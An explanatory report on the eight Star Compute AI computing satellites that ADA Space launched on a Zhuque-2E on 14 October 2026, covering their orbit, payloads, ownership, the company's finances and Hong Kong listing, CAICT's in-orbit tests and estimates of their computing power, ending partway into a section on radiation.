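# China's eight AI computing satellites of October 2026: payloads, computing power and operators

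## What was launched on 14 October 2026, and what is a computing satellite?

A computing satellite is a spacecraft whose main equipment is a set of processors for running AI models and other heavy calculations in orbit. Ordinary satellites carry mostly small computers for steering and housekeeping, and leave the demanding work to computers on the ground. On 14 October 2026, a Chinese rocket put eight computing satellites into orbit. ADA Space, a company from Chengdu, built them for Star Compute, its planned network of 2,800 satellites. 马 (2026) reported for the China News Service, in *一箭十星 朱雀二号改进型遥四运载火箭发射成功*, that 2,400 of the 2,800 are meant to run finished AI models and 400 are meant to train them.

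### The launch

A Zhuque-2E rocket, serial number Y4, lifted off at 19:40 Beijing time (11:40 UTC) from the Dongfeng commercial space innovation pilot zone, at the Jiuquan launch site in north-west China, and released ten satellites. Xinhua's *China's Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space* (2026) reported a complete success 70 minutes later. Eight of the satellites belong to Star Compute. The other two, Guangchuan-03 and 04, are laser communication test satellites from Lanta Intelligence.

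LandSpace, a private company in Beijing, makes the Zhuque-2E, a two-stage rocket that burns liquid methane with liquid oxygen. It can lift six tonnes to low Earth orbit or four tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit 500 kilometres up. This was the tenth flight of the Zhuque-2 series and came only 29 days after the ninth (Deng, 2026, *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*). Satellites of different shapes and weights had to share a nose cone 4.2 metres across. Ma Haijing, LandSpace's head of marketing, told the business news outlet Yicai that engineers fixed the satellites to the faces of a square central column, which also leaves room for large flat satellites in a stack (宋, 2026, *朱雀二号改进型遥四一箭十星，搭载计算星座组网卫星*).

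温 (2026), who covered the launch from the site, reported in *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用* that the eight satellites went into a dawn-dusk orbit. Such an orbit passes near the poles and stays above the line between day and night, so the Sun is to one side of the satellite almost all the time. The Earth moves about one degree a day around the Sun, so an orbit with a fixed orientation would drift out of line within weeks. At the right combination of height and tilt, the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of the orbit by the same amount each day and keeps it aligned. An orbit that turns this way is called sun-synchronous. The dawn-dusk version crosses the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening, local time.

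A dawn-dusk orbit suits a satellite full of processors because it provides nearly continuous solar power. In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite can spend more than a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. In a low dawn-dusk orbit, it passes through only short eclipses, in one season of the year.

The altitude and mass of the eight satellites do not seem to be public. The launch coverage gives neither, and it does not match the satellites to entries in tracking networks' catalogues of objects in orbit. The rocket's rated capacity gives a loose upper limit on mass. If the orbit is near 500 kilometres, the ten satellites on board weighed at most four tonnes together, or 400 kilograms each on average, though individual satellites could be much heavier or lighter.

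### The eight satellites and their equipment

Each satellite has a number in ADA Space's Xingshidai ("star era") series and its own name, which in several cases is the name of a company. The launch reports don't explain why the numbers jump from 39 to 44. The names and numbers below come from 温, with English translations where the Chinese has a plain meaning.

| Xingshidai number | Name | What is known of its role |
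|---|---|---|
| 39 | Dong Taikong (东太空, "East Space") | No separate role published |
| 44 | Dongfang Tiansuan (东方天算) | Pilot satellite for the planned Mingzhu ("Pearl") constellation |
| 45 | Liansheng Guoxing-1 (琏升国星一号) | No separate role published |
| 46 | Miniso YOYO (名创优品YOYO) | No separate role published |
| 47 | Dialogue (《对话》号) | No separate role published |
| 48 | Sichuan Science and Technology (四川科技) | No separate role published |
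| 49 | Bolite (铂力特) | No separate role published |
| 50 | Tiantie Technology – Satellite Vibration Isolation (天铁科技-卫星隔振) | No separate role published; the name points to vibration damping |

The entry for Xingshidai-44 comes from 第一财经's *29天两连发！朱雀二号改进型火箭“一箭十星”发射成功* (2026), Yicai's longer article on the launch. The article also gives the best clue to what the others carry, reporting that six of the eight have computing payloads from Dongfang Tiansuan, a Shanghai company that shares its name with one of the satellites. A payload is the equipment a satellite carries to do its job, as distinct from the body that powers, steers and supports it. These payloads combine processors with bulk storage, fast data exchange and a system that monitors their condition. The article does not identify the six satellites.

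The table also omits one satellite name, Libra. When test results came out in November, 钛媒体's *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* gave a nominal 32 PFLOPS (a unit explained below) for a Group 02 satellite with that name. The article doesn't give its Xingshidai number, so Libra could be any of the eight.

ADA Space announced the equipment for the group as a whole. According to 马, the satellites carry high-performance computing payloads, laser terminals for links to other satellites and to the ground, and low-light cameras. They are also meant to test a 10-kilowatt-class liquid cooling loop and very large fold-out radiators. The loop carries heat away from the processors, and the radiators give it off into space as infrared light, since there is no air to blow over the chips. The low-light cameras suit the orbit, whatever ADA Space's reasons for choosing them, because the ground directly below a dawn-dusk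 satellite is close to sunrise or sunset for most of each circuit. The announcement does not establish that every satellite has every item, and there is good reason to doubt it because one satellite is apparently much more powerful than the others.

### All of Group 02, or only its first batch?

Star Compute's first 12 satellites, Group 01, were launched in May 2025. The eight launched in October 2026 belong to Group 02 and, in reports from before and just after the launch, appeared to be only its first batch. 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划02组首批8颗卫星将于近期择机发射* (2026) relayed ADA Space's news of a send-off ceremony in Taizhou on 1 September for the "first batch of eight" satellites in Group 02. Deng wrote of the "first batch of the second group", and Yicai Global's *China's LandSpace Sends 10 New Satellites Into Space* (2026) also called them the first in the group.

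On 25 November, ADA Space published a stock exchange notice about its in-orbit tests. A summary by the financial news service 智通财经, *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026), describes Group 02 as a constellation of eight satellites and does not mention a second batch.

Some of the confusion may come from the Chinese wording. The phrase 宋 used on launch day can mean either the first batch of Group 02, which flies in a dawn-dusk orbit, or the group's first satellites in that kind of orbit. But the September phrase doesn't have this ambiguity, and it implies that more were to come.

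On 13 November ADA Space finished five more satellites and labelled them Group 03, to work with Groups 01 and 02 in orbit, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划03组卫星顺利下线* (2026). If the company still had Group 02 satellites to build, it could easily have given these five that label. So eight was probably the full size of Group 02 as of early December 2026. But the notice may have counted only the satellites in orbit, and a second batch may appear later under the same name.

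### From sending images down to processing them on board

An Earth-imaging satellite takes pictures and stores them. It can send them down only while it is above a ground station's horizon, and in low orbit each pass lasts about ten minutes at most. The station forwards the data to a computing centre, where software or an analyst looks for the information the customer wants.

The bottleneck is the short time a satellite spends in range of a ground station. The Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报's *一箭十星！浙产火箭朱雀二号送“算力”上天，太空计算时代真的来了* (2026) puts this contact time at little more than ten minutes a day. That is consistent with a satellite that has very few stations. Operators with antennas near the poles get much more, because a polar-orbiting satellite passes them on almost every orbit. Even so, at an illustrative one gigabit per second, fifteen minutes of contact transfers only about 112 gigabytes, and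 much of what a satellite photographs is open sea, desert or cloud tops. The newspaper also reports that over 90% of satellite data is wasted in space, but it gives no source, so this report does not rely on that figure.

A satellite with strong processors on board can analyze its images before sending data to the ground. When it photographs a forest, for example, a model on the satellite can check the image for signs of fire within seconds or minutes. The satellite then only has to send a short message with a position and a time, perhaps a few hundred bytes, instead of gigabytes of imagery. 都市快报 expects the time from picture to usable information to fall from days to minutes or even seconds.

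That forecast also depends on laser links, because even a message of a few hundred bytes has to wait if no station is in view. Without links between satellites, a computing satellite can finish its analysis in seconds but deliver it an hour later. A laser link is a beam of light that carries data between two satellites, or between a satellite and the ground. It can move far more data than most radio links, but each end has to aim at the other very precisely, and cloud can block the path to the ground. A satellite that is out of contact can use links between satellites to pass its message from one to the next until it reaches one above a station. 宋 points out that satellites also need these links to share computing work.

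Processing images on board also risks losing useful ones. If the model wrongly marks an image as empty and the satellite discards it, nobody on the ground will ever see it. An operator can reduce this risk by storing the originals for a while, but this takes up memory.

Computing satellites can also process data that did not originate in space. A user on the ground sends up a question or a sensor reading, a model in orbit processes it, and the satellite sends back the answer. Deng suggests that this could reduce dependence on data centres on Earth. 都市快报 describes a more modest use, which is to serve oceans, polar regions and disaster zones that lack cables and mobile masts. This use is easier to defend, because a robot in a desert may have no other computer within reach, while sending a request to orbit has no obvious benefit in a city with fibre connections.

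### Training, inference and the units of computing speed

Star Compute divides its satellites by the two kinds of work that AI models involve. A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the rules for combining them with an input. Inference means running a finished model. The processor takes a question or an image and uses the weights to calculate an answer, mainly by multiplying and adding, without changing the weights.

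Training sets a model's weights. The news site 界面新闻's *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) describes the training loop in its account of the November tests. The program runs data through the model and measures how far the result is from the right one. It then passes this error backwards through the model to calculate a gradient for every weight, which is how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, it adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error and starts again with new data.

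Each round of the training loop takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same data. Memory is often the harder limit, because the processor has to hold the gradients, and usually some running averages of them, as well as the weights. Training also takes a great many rounds, and an interruption, such as a power loss or an overheated chip, erases any unsaved progress. Interruptions do less harm to inference because each request is short and independent of the others.

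The usual unit of processor speed is the PFLOPS, a million billion (10<sup>15</sup>) floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a format like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the position of the point. A POPS is a million billion operations per second of any kind, including operations on whole numbers. Chinese reports often shorten both units to "P". 都市快报, for example, gives Groups 01 and 02 a combined speed of 50P, which it correctly explains as 50 million billion operations per second, but it does not state the type of operation.

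A chip's quoted computing power depends on the number format used. FP8 is a floating-point format with eight bits, which allow 256 different patterns, compared with 65,536 in a 16-bit format. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need less memory and circuitry, and a chip that supports both formats typically performs about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in 16 bits. The same chip can therefore be correctly listed at 2 PFLOPS in one table and 1 PFLOPS in another. The format also affects how much fits into memory, since a model with 32 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes in FP8 and 64 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

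Libra's 32 PFLOPS is its nominal computing power at FP8. Nominal computing power is the peak in the specification, the rate a processor would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. Real programs fall short of this peak because the units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

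## Who built the satellites, and who owns and operates them?

ADA Space built the eight satellites, LandSpace launched them, and Dongfang Tiansuan supplied six computing payloads. Ownership is harder to establish because ADA Space sells some of its satellites, keeps others, and also sells naming rights.

### A private company with a confusing name

Lu Chuan founded ADA Space on 3 May 2018 and is still its chairman. Its registered office is in Chengdu, according to the English edition of its listing documents on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site. Its short Chinese name is 国星宇航 (Guoxing Yuhang). The cover of its first listing application, from January 2025, gives its official English name as "Adaspace Technology Co., Ltd." China Daily (2026) translated the name as "GuoXing Aerospace Technology".

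Some English reports mistakenly name the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) instead, a very large group owned by the central government that makes the Long March rockets. The two companies are easy to confuse because both Chinese names contain a word usually translated as "aerospace", and the 国星 in ADA Space's name means roughly "national star". They also appear in the same launch news, because ADA Space's 12 satellites of May 2025 flew on a Long March 2D. The October launch had no such link to CASC, since LandSpace is also private.

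The shareholder table in ADA Space's second listing application, from May 2026, includes local government investors but not CASC. Three companies belonging to the city of Taizhou, where ADA Space opened a satellite plant in February 2026, held 1.74% between them, and a fund belonging to Guangdong province held 2.60%. An investment company of Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, held 0.15%.

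Lu controlled 30.77% of the votes in May. Partnerships he controls held 22.83% of the shares, and about eight percentage points of his votes came from smaller shareholders who had agreed to vote as he directed until the listing. The new shares sold in November would have diluted the partnerships' stake to about 21.7%. He leads the largest group of shareholders but has no majority.

### What ADA Space sells

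ADA Space has two main businesses. It builds satellites and provides services for them, and it sells what it calls satellite-based solutions, mostly software and data products for city management, digital models of cities, tourism and games. The figures below are from the summary of the May 2026 application and are in millions of yuan, except for the margin.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
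| Total revenue | 507.5 | 553.5 | 702.7 |
| AI computing satellites | 0 | 77.7 | 224.8 |
| Satellite-based solutions | 460.3 | 440.9 | 443.8 |
| Gross margin | 14.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| Net loss | 139.3 | 177.2 | 255.9 |

Computing satellites account for all of the growth since 2023, but their gross margin is low. It fell from 15.7% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2025, mainly because ADA Space wrote down a project that cost more than its contract was worth. The company describes the project, which included its first flat, stackable satellite with high computing power, as an investment in cheaper future launches.

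The net loss for 2025 includes 93.2 million yuan of non-cash share awards to managers, employees and advisers, and 95.0 million yuan of write-downs, mostly on unpaid customer bills more than two years old. Five customers accounted for 78% of that year's revenue, so one customer paying late can have a large effect on the company's finances.

By 4 May 2026, the cut-off date for the application, ADA Space had launched 27 satellites in 14 missions. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Space Ventures Accelerate Global Expansion with Record Satellite Export* (2026) gave totals of 35 satellites and 15 missions in early November, an increase that matches the October launch of eight satellites. The number still working is probably lower, because ADA Space designs its satellites to last three to five years and launched the first in December 2018.

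ADA Space's orders have grown much faster. In May, the company reported orders for 37 AI satellites, worth 1,231.2 million yuan. ChinaTechNews put the November total at 3.475 billion yuan for 114 satellites, almost five times the company's 2025 revenue. The average price hardly changed, at 33 million yuan per satellite in May and 30 million in November, so the increase came from the number of satellites. The November total comes from a trade press report, and the summary of the May application does not name the customers for the 37 satellites.

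### The Hong Kong listing

ADA Space's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 13 November 2026 under the code 06935. The company sold 30.121 million shares at HK$24.90 each and received about HK$652 million after costs, according to 东方财富网's *国星宇航登陆港交所主板 港股迎来“太空AI第一股”* (2026). The new shares made up about 5% of the company's total after the offering, according to 东方财富网's *“太空AI第一股”国星宇航登陆港股，上市首日早盘两度破发* (2026). The shares closed their first day at HK$24.02, down 3.5%, which valued the company at HK$14.47 billion.

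Before the listing, in April 2026, ADA Space raised 3.55 billion yuan in a private funding round that valued it at 11.55 billion yuan. The listing raised about 570 million yuan at the exchange rate in the application, less than a sixth as much. The listing matters here mainly because it brought new disclosure requirements, and the first test results from Group 02 were published in a stock exchange notice.

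### Who owns the eight satellites?

When a customer orders a satellite, ADA Space usually spends about three weeks designing it and four months building it, then arranges the launch and hands the satellite over in orbit. The customer can then pay ADA Space to keep controlling it. This service covers tracking the satellite, receiving its status data and sending it commands, except instructions for imaging tasks. ADA Space may therefore operate a satellite it built without owning it or deciding what it photographs.

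In the application, ADA Space distinguishes satellites that it operates for itself from satellites that customers own. Both kinds can share a rocket. In January 2026, a launch failure destroyed two experimental ADA Space satellites. One was a 3D-printed satellite for a customer, under a contract worth about 2.5 million yuan. The other was for the company's own tests and had cost about 6 million yuan. A shared launch therefore does not show that the eight October satellites have the same owner.

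ADA Space also reported that in March 2026 it signed an agreement with a launch company to send up "our eight AI computing satellites" later that year. The number and the year fit the October launch. The word "our" is weak evidence that ADA Space owns the satellites, since the company also uses "our AI computing satellites" when reporting its profit margin on satellites it has sold.

ADA Space attributes much of its 2025 revenue growth to satellite sales after the launch of the 12 satellites in the earlier Group 01, so customers must have paid for at least some of them. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, counts the same 12 in its own network. A satellite can therefore be part of Star Compute even if ADA Space doesn't own it.

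The application's summary and company history chapter don't name an owner for any Group 02 satellite, and neither does the launch coverage. Radio licences might help identify the owners, but the summary does not list them by satellite. A Chinese satellite needs a frequency permit and a station licence from the industry ministry before launch, and the project needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. ADA Space had approval for 60 more satellites by May, after admitting that five of its earlier ones lacked a required approval.

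ADA Space probably controls all eight satellites in flight, since it sells flight control as a service, arranged the launch, and has reported on their tests in orbit. The Bamboo Works' *Riding on the space fever, Adaspace eyes Hong Kong listing* describes the company's plan to become more of an operator, focusing on running its network and selling computing services from it starting in 2028.

In February 2026, ADA Space voluntarily gave up its surveying and mapping certificate. It then stopped the work that required one, chiefly collecting satellite images, sending them to the ground and decoding them, and it now buys images from other companies. Yet eight months later it launched satellites with low-light cameras. A customer or partner with the right certificate may be in charge of the cameras, or their use may not count as surveying. The published descriptions of the cameras do not include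 enough detail to tell.

### What do the names on the satellites mean?

A company's name on a satellite can mean that the company bought it, supplied a part or paid for publicity. ADA Space sells such publicity. Its application groups "naming and branding services" with satellite structural parts, teaching materials and models in one revenue line, and the application's summary does not list naming income separately. The combined line brought in 31.9 million yuan in 2025, with a gross margin of 56.6%. Its gross profit was 18.0 million yuan, slightly more than the 17.1 million yuan ADA Space made on AI computing satellites.

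Miniso, the retail chain Xingshidai-46 is named after, has the clearest link to ADA Space. Miniso's chairman and chief executive, Ye Guofu, invested 160 million yuan of his own money in the April funding round and received 1.38% of ADA Space's shares. This personal investment does not show that Miniso bought a satellite. Because Miniso is a retailer, the most likely explanation for the name seems to be a naming deal, perhaps one that came out of the investment.

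Two of the industrial companies may have supplied parts or used the flight to test a product, though this is a guess based on their lines of business. Bright Laser Technologies, the Bolite of Xingshidai-49, specializes in metal 3D printing, and ADA Space prints satellite structures at a plant in Chongzhou. Tiantie makes vibration-damping products for railways, and the full name of Xingshidai-50 refers to vibration isolation for satellites.

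The name Liansheng Guoxing-1 combines the name of another company, Liansheng, with "Guoxing" from ADA Space's Chinese name, and the number suggests that more satellites may follow. This looks more like a joint project than an advertisement. The "Dialogue" satellite shares its name with a business talk show on China Central Television, and its obvious purpose is publicity, whoever paid for it.

Bright Laser, Tiantie and Liansheng held no ADA Space shares in their own names in May 2026. They could still have had an indirect interest, because many of the shareholders are investment funds and the application does not name all of the funds' smaller partners. No filing found so far shows whether any of the five names reflects a purchase, a supply contract or a fee.

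### Dongfang Tiansuan and the Pearl Constellation

Dongfang Tiansuan has a stronger claim to a satellite than the other companies, because Xingshidai-44 carries its name and is the pilot satellite for the company's planned network, the Pearl Constellation. Dongfang Tiansuan reports in its statement *太空计算“明珠星座”计划启航，上海东方天算6台太空计算载荷首发入轨* (上海科技, 2026) that it developed the six computing payloads in-house and adapted them to the satellites' power supplies, data connections and cooling. The company credits ADA Space with the launch in the same statement but does not mention who owns Xingshidai-44.

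The Pearl Constellation is a separate network from Star Compute. 江 (2026) reported in China Science Daily, in *打造吉瓦级天基计算星座，“明珠星座计划”正式启动*, that the plan officially began at a forum in Shanghai on 13 September 2026, a month before the launch. Dongfang Tiansuan leads the plan under the guidance of Shanghai's science and technology commission, and its partners include Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Twenty-seven companies and institutes signed cooperation agreements at the forum, including Alibaba Cloud, the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that builds small satellites.

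The long-term goal is a constellation whose computing equipment would use a gigawatt of electrical power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. ADA Space designed the new cooling loop in Group 02 for a load of around 10 kilowatts, and at that level a gigawatt would require 100,000 satellites. The plan's earlier target is to gradually complete a worldwide service by 2030, but the September report gives no number of satellites for it.

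Liu Jingjing, the chief executive of Dongfang Tiansuan, told Yicai that data centres on the ground can still meet China's demand for AI, and that the reasons for planning a computing network in low Earth orbit are mainly strategic (胡, 2026, *上海要把吉瓦级算力搬上太空，“明珠星座”瞄准近地轨道算力网*). The company intends to test Chinese-made processors, optical computing and new power systems on a series of trial satellites before it builds the network.

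Dong Chaofeng of Biren, one of the 27 partners, was even more cautious. He said that most computers in orbit work alone and that joining them into clusters would take another two or three years. He saw no sense in aiming for a model with a trillion weights in space within three years. His caution is somewhat more credible because he had a commercial interest in being optimistic.

Some of the same investors back both networks. The solar manufacturers JinkoSolar and Trina Solar are Pearl partners, and companies or funds connected with each of them bought ADA Space shares in April 2026. Dongfang Tiansuan itself is not in the shareholder table. Xingshidai-44 belongs to both constellations, so a tally of China's computing satellites based on the operators' announcements could count it twice.

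### CAICT and the route of the test results

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested Group 02 after launch. CAICT is a public research institute directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to 智通财经's summary of ADA Space's notice. ADA Space calls the tests "third-party", and CAICT is separate from the company.

The ministry that oversees CAICT has closer ties to ADA Space. It issues the radio licences that the company's satellites need, and it has repeatedly singled the company out for support. In 2021 it gave ADA Space a prize in an AI innovation programme and named it a "little giant", a title for promising specialist firms. In June 2025 it selected the company's space computing centre for a programme to strengthen computing power. CAICT itself had already tested ADA Space's work in March 2026, when robots on the ground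 used computing power in orbit. CAICT is not a fully disinterested judge, because its ministry promotes the industry, though none of this suggests that the results are wrong.

Testing in orbit also limits any examiner's independence. CAICT could not attach its own meters to a satellite after launch, so its data had to come from instruments already on board and reach the ground by radio or laser, presumably with ADA Space's help. A full test report would identify which readings CAICT took itself and which it received from the company.

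Investors learned of the results from the stock exchange notice of 25 November 2026, twelve days after the listing. A listed company's directors are responsible for the accuracy of such notices, and the exchange does not check their technical content. The news sites 界面新闻 and 钛媒体 also carried the results under identical headlines, which suggests that both worked from the same press text.

In the notice, ADA Space writes that CAICT had "recently" released a first batch of test data. 智通财经's summary gives no title or place of publication for that release, and the coverage doesn't point to a CAICT document, though one may exist. Without it, readers have CAICT's findings only in ADA Space's wording, and in one place it is hard to tell those findings from ADA Space's own claims. The list of results that CAICT is said to have confirmed includes a comparison with a Google satellite. The notice bases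 that comparison on "public information", and no test of ADA Space's satellites could have confirmed it.

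## What processors do they carry, and how much computing power is that?

No public source seems to name the makers of the eight satellites' processors. ADA Space and Dongfang Tiansuan have published speeds and, for six of the payloads, a storage size. By those figures, the eight satellites and the 12 older ones of Group 01 together have about as much computing power as 25 Nvidia H100 chips, most of it in Libra. That many chips would fill just over three ordinary AI servers.

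### From Libra 10 to Libra 32P

ADA Space presented its plans for Group 02 on 13 October 2025 in Tai'an, Shandong province. It also unveiled the Libra 10 (L-10) satellite, with more than 10 POPS of computing power, according to Taibo Network's *The "Libra 10" satellite made its debut* (2025). The full headline reads like a machine translation and mistakenly credits the plan to CASC.

In May 2026 ADA Space gave investors a similar figure. It said its AI payloads had gone through seven generations, from just over 5 trillion operations per second in the first to at least 10 POPS in the seventh, and that it expected to fly the seventh that year. By November 钛媒体 was calling the satellite in orbit "Libra 32P" in its report on the tests, so the number in the name appears to be the nominal computing power.

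None of the coverage explains why the figure rose from 10 to 32. The first figure was only a minimum, and three seventh-generation payloads in one satellite would total a little over 30. The method of counting may also have changed. ADA Space did not give a number format for Libra 10, and a chip rated at 16 PFLOPS in a 16-bit format can usually be rated at 32 in FP8. We therefore can't tell from the two figures how much the hardware improved in a year.

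The 32 PFLOPS figure is among the results that CAICT confirmed, but it is not a measured speed. 智通财经's summary of the stock exchange notice calls it the satellite's nominal computing power. CAICT may have compared the installed equipment with its specification, but the summary gives no speed that the satellite reached while running a program.

### The six payloads from Dongfang Tiansuan

Each of Dongfang Tiansuan's payloads has a peak of about 2 PFLOPS and 16 terabytes of storage, according to the company's statement in 上海科技. The company does not give the number format for the PFLOPS figure. It designed the payloads to run finished models, and says their functions include loading a model, running inference and outputting the results. It does not mention training, and the training results published in November come from Libra.

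The 16 terabytes of storage could hold 250 copies of a model with 32 billion weights, which takes up 64 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A satellite would need more than 140 days to send down that much data at the illustrative rate used earlier, one gigabit per second for fifteen minutes a day. Storage on this scale therefore makes most sense for data that stays on board, such as images waiting for analysis.

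ADA Space hasn't published how much storage Libra has, or how much memory, which is faster and holds data while the processor works on it. The training test gives some idea of the memory, because Libra updated all of the roughly 32 billion weights in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. This usually takes around 16 bytes per weight for the weights themselves, the gradients and the running averages, or about 512 gigabytes in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so Libra must have several processors working together, unless ADA Space used a method that needs less memory or moved part of the data to slower memory.

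### Where do the 50 POPS come from?

ADA Space puts Star Compute's total computing power at "about 50 POPS" according to 智通财经's summary, and "nearly 50 POPS" according to 东方财富网's *总算力规模达近50POPS！ 全球在轨最大算力星座在中国* (2026) and ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026), a press release. 都市快报 had already reported 50P in its launch coverage, before anyone could have tested the new satellites in orbit, so the total came from specifications.

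ADA Space has not published a breakdown, but the separate announcements nearly add up.

| Part of the network | Published computing power | Number format |
|---|---|---|
| Libra | 32 PFLOPS | FP8 |
| Six Dongfang Tiansuan payloads | 6 × 2 = 12 PFLOPS | Unknown |
| Group 01 (12 satellites) | Up to 5 POPS | Unknown |
| The eighth satellite of Group 02 | No figure | Unknown |
| Sum | About 49 | Mixed |

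This reconstruction assumes that Libra is not one of the six satellites with a Dongfang Tiansuan payload. That leaves about 1 POPS for the eighth satellite, which may have a small computer, a negligible one or none. A 2 POPS payload on that satellite would raise the sum to 51, which fits "about 50" but not "nearly 50". If Libra is one of the six, and its 32 PFLOPS already includes that payload, the sum falls to 47 and two other satellites account for the rest. The published total is too rounded to determine which case is right.

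The figures in the sum may also use different number formats. If Dongfang Tiansuan's 2 PFLOPS refers to a 16-bit format, its payloads might reach 4 PFLOPS each in FP8, which would raise the sum to 61. The good match at 49 suggests that either Dongfang Tiansuan was already using an eight-bit format or ADA Space added the numbers without converting them.

Libra has between about half and about two thirds of the network's nominal computing power, depending on the reading. At the higher share, a fault that disabled Libra would cut the total for 20 satellites from about 49 to 17.

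### What would that be on the ground?

Nvidia introduced the H100 chip in 2022, and people still use it as a yardstick for AI computing. Its most powerful version is rated at just under 2 PFLOPS at FP8. Libra therefore has the computing power of about 16 H100s, and the whole of Star Compute has that of about 25. If the number formats match, each Dongfang Tiansuan payload matches one H100. A standard AI server holds eight of these chips. Large AI data centres have tens of thousands of chips or more, many of them faster than the H100.

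The comparison could overstate Libra's computing power by a factor of two. Nvidia publishes a second FP8 figure for the H100, almost 4 PFLOPS, which applies only if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero and the chip skips them. Most models don't have this pattern, called structured sparsity. Nvidia uses the higher figure for its DGX H100 server, whose eight chips come to 32 PFLOPS. ADA Space does not say whether Libra's 32 PFLOPS assumes sparsity. If it does, Libra has the computing power of eight H100s, or one DGX H100 server. We can't infer who made Libra's chips from the matching figure, because many combinations of processors could add up to 32 PFLOPS.

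The size of Libra's power supply might have settled the matter, but it is not public. The cooling loop's rating of around 10 kilowatts is only a rough guide. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so sixteen would need 11.2 kilowatts and eight would need 5.6, before counting the rest of the computer. Either total could fit a "10-kilowatt-class" satellite, and newer chips do more work per watt. A computing power of 32 PFLOPS therefore appears possible with that much cooling.

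### How much of this can a program use?

How far a program falls short of the nominal computing power depends on the job.

The number format limits training in particular. In the most precise common version of FP8, the next number after 1 is 1.125. If a training step should raise a weight from 1 to 1.01, the result is rounded back to 1 and the update is lost. Training programs therefore keep a more precise copy of the weights and often do part of the arithmetic in 16 or 32 bits, where the peak speed is lower. The reports on Libra's training run do not give its number format. If Libra did all the multiplication in 16 bits, its peak for that job was probably nearer 16 PFLOPS than 32.

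Inference more often runs into the limits of memory. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the processor has to read all the weights. Take a single user putting questions to a 32-billion-weight model in FP8 on an H100, which can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory:

- Reading 32 gigabytes of weights takes about 9.6 milliseconds.
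- The arithmetic for one token, about 64 billion operations, takes about 0.03 milliseconds at peak speed.

The arithmetic units are busy for about 0.3% of the time. An operator can greatly raise this share by answering many users at once, because the processor then reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. A satellite with only a few requests cannot do this, so its memory speed is a better guide to how quickly it will answer than its PFLOPS figure. Neither company has published its memory speed.

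Power and heat also limit computing. Processors slow down or pause when they get too hot or when the satellite needs electricity for something else, and an operator may run them below full speed to make them last longer. Libra's longest published training run in a single orbit lasted 45 minutes and 33 seconds, according to ACN Newswire. A low orbit takes about 95 minutes, so if Libra worked for 45 minutes of each one and then switched off, it would average about 15 PFLOPS, or about half its peak. ADA Space does not say why the run ended, and Libra may be able to work for longer.

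钛媒体 and 界面新闻 both report that the CAICT tests help the industry distinguish "paper" computing power from what is really usable in orbit. That would be valuable, but neither gives a measured speed. One more number from the training run would be enough to estimate it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the amount of useful arithmetic is roughly

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

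At a constant 32 PFLOPS, Libra could have done about 8.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in 45 minutes and 33 seconds, enough to train a model with 32 billion weights on about 455 million tokens. Well-run training programs on the ground often reach 30% to 50% of a chip's peak, which here would mean roughly 140 to 230 million tokens. The coverage of the tests does not give the number of tokens. If it was 45 million, Libra was running at about a tenth of its nominal power.

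### Whose chips are they?

ADA Space's launch announcement, relayed in 凤凰网科技's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026), mentions only "high-performance computing payloads". The November press release and Dongfang Tiansuan do not name a chip or chip maker either.

ADA Space has described the general design of its AI payloads. They combine graphics processors (GPUs), which do many similar calculations at once, with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The GPUs run the AI models, while the FPGAs handle control signals and prepare incoming data. The company buys ready-made computing modules and adds spares, and it has also paid an outside firm to develop modules. It has not named that firm or confirmed that Libra follows the same design.

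Other operators have been more open. *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, a report by 汪 (2026) for Zhejiang Online, describes a satellite launched on 24 July 2026 for the Three-Body Computing Constellation, the network led by Zhejiang Lab. Its computing payload uses a GPU from MetaX, a Chinese company that helped develop the satellite and has the same name as it. MetaX had an obvious interest in the publicity. A Chinese chip maker that supplied Libra would have had the same interest, so the silence about Libra's supplier is a little surprising, though a supplier can have commercial or political reasons to avoid publicity.

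Dongfang Tiansuan's partnerships don't show whether its six payloads in orbit use Chinese chips. The Pearl Constellation plan calls for Chinese technology throughout, but the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX joined it only a month before launch, when the payloads must have been finished or nearly finished. After the launch, Dongfang Tiansuan still listed payloads with Chinese-made computing hardware among its future tests. This could mean that the six now in orbit use foreign chips, but it is weak evidence because the Chinese wording could also refer to continuing tests that have already begun.

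The choice of processor matters for the planned network of 2,800 satellites because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, on terms that have changed several times. A company can build one powerful satellite from a small stock of imported chips, but the full network needs a dependable supply.

### What does radiation do to ordinary chips?

Commercial processors are designed for use under the Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field, which stop most fast charged particles from space. The magnetic field still partly protects a satellite in low orbit. But a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes near both poles, where that protection is weakest, on every circuit, and several times a day it crosses the South Atlantic, where the inner radiation belt dips closest to the Earth.

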